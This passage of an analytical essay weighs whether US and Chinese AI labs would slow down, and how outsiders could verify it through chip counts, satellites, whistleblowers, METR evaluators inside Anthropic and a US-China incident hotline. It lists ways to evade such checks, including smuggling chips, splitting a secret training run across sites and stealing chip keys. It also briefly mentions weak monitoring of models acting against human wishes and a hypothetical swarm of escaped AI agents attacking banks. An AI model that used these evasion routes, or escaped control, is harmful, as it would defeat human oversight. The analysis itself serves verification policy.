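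Amodei has answered some of this. In his first essay he wrote that Anthropic had argued for well-considered regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In the second he says the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also opposes weakening existing liability law, and argues that a company that complies with an AI law should still be responsible for harm it causes through lack of care. A company seeking regulatory capture would be more likely to ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting rules.

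Mowshowitz, who supports much of what Amodei asks for, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and has sometimes been forced to act by circumstances. His deeper objection is to the strategy that Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which Anthropic sets an example that other companies have to match. Anthropic has to stay near the front to do this, which pushes its competitors to go faster as well as to be safer. If he is right, a company can speed up the race even if it sincerely wants to slow it down.

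Marketing is a poor explanation for some of the evidence, since few companies would choose to advertise that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the essays, which made their authors look responsible and required little sacrifice.

### The five questions for US labs

The answers use the same likelihood terms as those for Chinese labs.

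| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can they? | Any leading lab can very likely stop training for a few weeks. One that stopped alone for a year would very likely lose its lead. | High on short stops, moderate on long ones |
| Do they mean to? | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI likely mean it when they ask for shared limits. They are unlikely to be planning a long slowdown on their own. | Moderate |
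| Would they do so whatever the other side does? | They would very likely keep some safeguards and withhold some findings. A leading lab is very unlikely to slow down for a year while its rivals continue. | Moderate |
| What would hold them to it? | Reputation, staff and the threat of lawsuits would likely preserve safeguards that cost little. They are unlikely to stop a company from rewriting a promise that threatens its lead. | Moderate |
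| Can an outsider check? | Outsiders can very likely find serious weaknesses in a released model. They are unlikely to learn of a dangerous unreleased model before its maker tells them. | High on released models, moderate on unreleased ones |

The third question can be answered with more confidence for US labs than for Chinese labs, because nobody has seen what Chinese labs do while US labs hold back. Throughout this period, US labs have faced rivals who were not holding back, so everything they have done is evidence of how they behave under that pressure.

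METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually good access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Competition therefore limits what outsiders can see as well as what the labs are willing to promise.

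Most of the evidence also comes from two companies, while the restraint claim is about all US labs capable of building something dangerous. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but they have offered fewer signs of restraint, and outside graders gave xAI a failing mark. If there are five capable labs, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 33 per cent. Their decisions are probably not independent, since one lab that went ahead would give the other four a reason to follow.

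The same arithmetic makes the claim about China more likely to be true, because it requires only one Chinese lab to build the capability. If each of five Chinese labs also had an 80 per cent chance of holding back, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one would build it. Someone could therefore think the labs in both countries are equally responsible and still expect a dangerous model from each.

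## What outsiders could check in both countries

Outsiders could test either claim only if they could tell what a lab was doing. To test the claim about Chinese labs, they would have to see whether those labs were still training larger models during an American pause. To test the claim that US labs will hold back, they would have to see whether a US lab that had found a dangerous capability went on to train a stronger model.

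Most proposals concentrate on compute, because a large training run needs many thousands of chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that governments could eventually check rules on large AI projects in six largely independent ways, using security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

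| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How someone could evade it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much compute a company or country has | What the chips are doing | Smuggling, front companies, renting abroad | Yes, as rough estimates |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the computers inside are for | Spreading chips out, or using existing sites | Yes |
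| Reports of training runs | Runs that a developer declares | Runs that it hides | Not reporting | Partly, in the EU |
| Checks built into chips | A chip's location and, in future designs, its work | Chips without the feature | Stealing a chip's secret key, or keeping it offline | Location checks only |
| Inspection | Whether declared sites follow the rules | Undeclared sites | Moving the work elsewhere | Not between the US and China |
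| Whistleblowers | Plans as well as activity | Small projects with loyal or frightened staff | Telling each person very little | Yes in the US, hardly in China |
| Tests of released models | What a finished model can do | Unreleased models | Keeping the best model private | Yes |

### Buildings, reports and chips

Satellites can find a large data centre because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and removing that heat takes a lot of visible cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell whether the centre is training models or serving customers. Training usually draws power steadily for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day, so someone with electricity meter readings might be able to tell which is happening. But foreigners cannot read Chinese electricity meters, and an operator could run both kinds of work together to make the pattern less clear.

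A government can learn what the chips are doing from developers' reports, if the developers are honest. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered US developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the rule is aimed at models they bring to the European market, so a secret internal model could escape it.

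A chip could help confirm such reports by proving roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must have come from no more than about 150 kilometres away. A smuggler who has taken the chip to another continent can slow the reply but cannot speed it up enough to make the chip seem nearby. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025. Huawei's chips would need their own version, and the Chinese government distrusts the idea. After US lawmakers proposed compulsory tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China.

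Checking what a chip computes is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. A developer would then have to show that the snapshots came from runs it had declared. Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a secret run used 18 per cent of a company's chips, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include none of them is 0.82²⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. But the sample would never include chips that the company left off its list.

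### Inspectors and insiders

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with undeclared sites. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors mostly monitor declared sites, using visits, seals, cameras and operating records, and that this system largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium production because it needs large or detectable facilities, whereas a country can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory.

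AI development is similarly divided, because training a powerful general model takes an enormous number of chips, but improving its hacking or biology skills afterwards may take relatively few. Allison and Herzog distinguish governments that hide a weapons programme from those that hedge by building up the ability openly under a legal civilian programme and deciding about weapons later. A government that wanted a dangerous AI model could hedge by letting its companies train ordinary commercial ones, and inspectors would find nothing wrong until the last and smallest step, when the dangerous skills were improved.

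Of the sources in the table, only insiders can report intentions directly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and other labs of "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job in public protest is evidence that a person believes the accusation, but outsiders also need documents or dates they can check. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a government project could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

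### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors with some of an insider's knowledge. In September, Amodei proposed that they check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic on these terms.

The six people from METR have company computers, desks and internal tools at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is about the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has told its employees to speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on AI safety. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models, but it will share the design if it decides a risk assessment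 needs it.

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what counts. METR can still say publicly how much access it had. Readers can't see what a company has removed, so METR's statement may be their only sign that something important is missing.

METR has published several reviews since September, but Anthropic had more control over them than the October terms allow. 春夏冬 describes one from 20 October, which Anthropic could have blocked or cut but did not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk. From examples in the private version of Anthropic's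 risk report, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

A second case shows more clearly what access can add. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

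In its fuller assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but scores from unreleased models ruled that out.

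*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR has criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But a company is most likely to revoke access when outside checks matter most, such as when it has decided to break a promise.

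Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid by the government or from a fund with several contributors, but neither source of funding exists yet.

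Other American labs have also given outsiders some access. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. No Chinese lab has announced a similar arrangement. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory publish tests of Chinese models, but testing a model does not show how a company trains the next one. Chinese regulators could probably demand the access that METR has, but they would have little reason to share their findings with foreigners.

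### The state visit and the hotline

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports both the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, but with "AI" instead of "SI", so neither side appears to have claimed more than the other accepted.

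In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to keep people in control of advanced models and how to test them. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government unless Washington called first.

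| Information | Would it flow under the September agreement? |
|---|---|
| Warnings of serious AI incidents | Yes, if the government concerned knows and decides to send one |
| Methods for testing models | Expected |
| Numbers and locations of chips | No |
| Training runs in progress | No |
| Abilities of unreleased models | No, except perhaps after an incident |
| Proof that a lab has slowed down | No |

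A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether July's break-in at Hugging Face would have required a call. Each government can also share only what its companies tell it.

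The hotline therefore can't verify restraint, but it could provide evidence about intentions. A warning about something already in the newspapers would show very little, but if one government reported an embarrassing incident that the other would probably never have discovered, that would be a credible sign of good faith, because it could have avoided the embarrassment by staying silent.

### A secret training run

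Suppose a lab could train a frontier model on 300,000 H100-equivalents in four months. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw 420 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 350,000 American homes use. These figures are assumptions, but they give a rough sense of the scale of the operation someone would have to hide.

A new site large enough for the whole run would be hard to hide in either country, because construction would take many months and require large power lines and cooling plants. Analysts have already found Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is just over a quarter of that size.

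The lab could split the run between ten ordinary-looking sites, although training across long distances is harder. If analysts had a 30 per cent chance of recognising each site, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But to recognise a site, analysts would have to work out that the lab was using the chips there for a secret run, and satellites can't show that.

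The simplest option would be to use publicly known data centres. The run would need about 18 per cent of the computing power available to OpenAI, so OpenAI could move chips from other work without buying or building anything. The same run would need about 11 per cent of the computing power available to all Chinese firms combined. A single Chinese company might need chips from its rivals or the state, which would involve more people and leave less computing power for customers.

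Smuggled chips weaken that advantage for outside observers. The low and high estimates of how many have reached China differ by more than four times the number the secret run needs, so counting chips could not rule out the run.

| Sign | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| A new site for the whole run | Permits, power contracts and satellites would very likely reveal it | Satellites would likely reveal it |
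| Chips taken from other work | Hard to notice at the largest companies | Easier to notice, unless the chips were smuggled |
| Staff who talk | Likely within months | Unlikely to reach foreigners |
| Evaluators on site | Likely to notice at Anthropic, if the company kept its agreement | No known arrangement |
| A much better model on release | Visible, but too late to prevent the run | Visible, but too late to prevent the run |

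An American training run would therefore leave few physical signs, and outsiders would probably learn of it from people who knew about it. A Chinese run would put more strain on the national supply of chips, but the people who knew about it would be less able to speak. Governments can also intercept messages and recruit spies, so officials in each country may know more about the other's labs than the public does.

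### Trade secrets and military work

Labs and governments have good reasons to fear inspection. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models could help its competitors even by accident, and a foreign inspector might do so on purpose. Many data centres also handle private customer data, and some are used for military work.

Anthropic responds by keeping the group small and limiting what it sees. The six METR staff work under an enforceable contract, METR keeps its other employees away from their work, and the six normally have no access to the models' design. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who also work with competing firms. But attackers also target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

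Publishing the conclusions without the evidence protects secrets too, but then the public has to trust the evaluator. Americans may accept METR's word about Anthropic. Chinese officials have less reason to trust a group based in California, and Americans would feel the same about a Chinese group's report on DeepSeek.

Researchers who work on nuclear disarmament have built prototypes of a device called an information barrier, which measures a warhead but shows inspectors only whether it passed the test. A similar device in a data centre could confirm that no training run had exceeded an agreed size without revealing the model. Both countries would have to examine the device's design, since each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it or a way to cheat.

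Military data centres are the hardest case. Neither army would be likely to accept an agreement that included them, but exempting them would let a government move a forbidden project into one. Negotiators could compromise by limiting how many chips the exempt sites may hold, which inspectors could check by counting deliveries without going inside. Even a limit too low for training a frontier model would leave enough chips to adapt a finished model for hacking or weapons research.

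### What nobody can see and what nobody has looked for

People often call both labs and governments secretive, but some of the missing evidence is missing only because nobody has publicly collected it.

| Unknown | Why | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What the best unreleased models can do, in either country | Hidden | Evaluators with inside access |
| Whether China has a secret AGI project | Hidden | Inspection, spies or defectors |
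| The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report | Hidden | A subpoena from Congress |
| How much Chinese labs gain from distillation | Mostly not examined | Training the same model with and without American outputs |
| How often US labs publish safety tests, counted as SemiAnalysis counted Chinese ones | Apparently not examined | The same count for US models |
| Whether open Chinese models help beginners with laboratory biology | Apparently not examined | A trial with harmless organisms |
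| How China would respond to equal limits without new chip controls | Nobody has publicly asked | An offer |

Outsiders could run the experiments and do the count without a treaty or Chinese permission. A university could do the count in a few weeks, and the biology trial would use models that anyone can download. An offer of equal limits would be a bigger political step, but even a refusal would be informative if the terms were fair.

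Outsiders also don't know what a lab would do in a long pause, but the reason is different. The executives and officials who would decide may not have made up their minds, and their choice could depend on what the other side had just done, so even an inspector with access to every document in Beijing or San Francisco might not find the answer.
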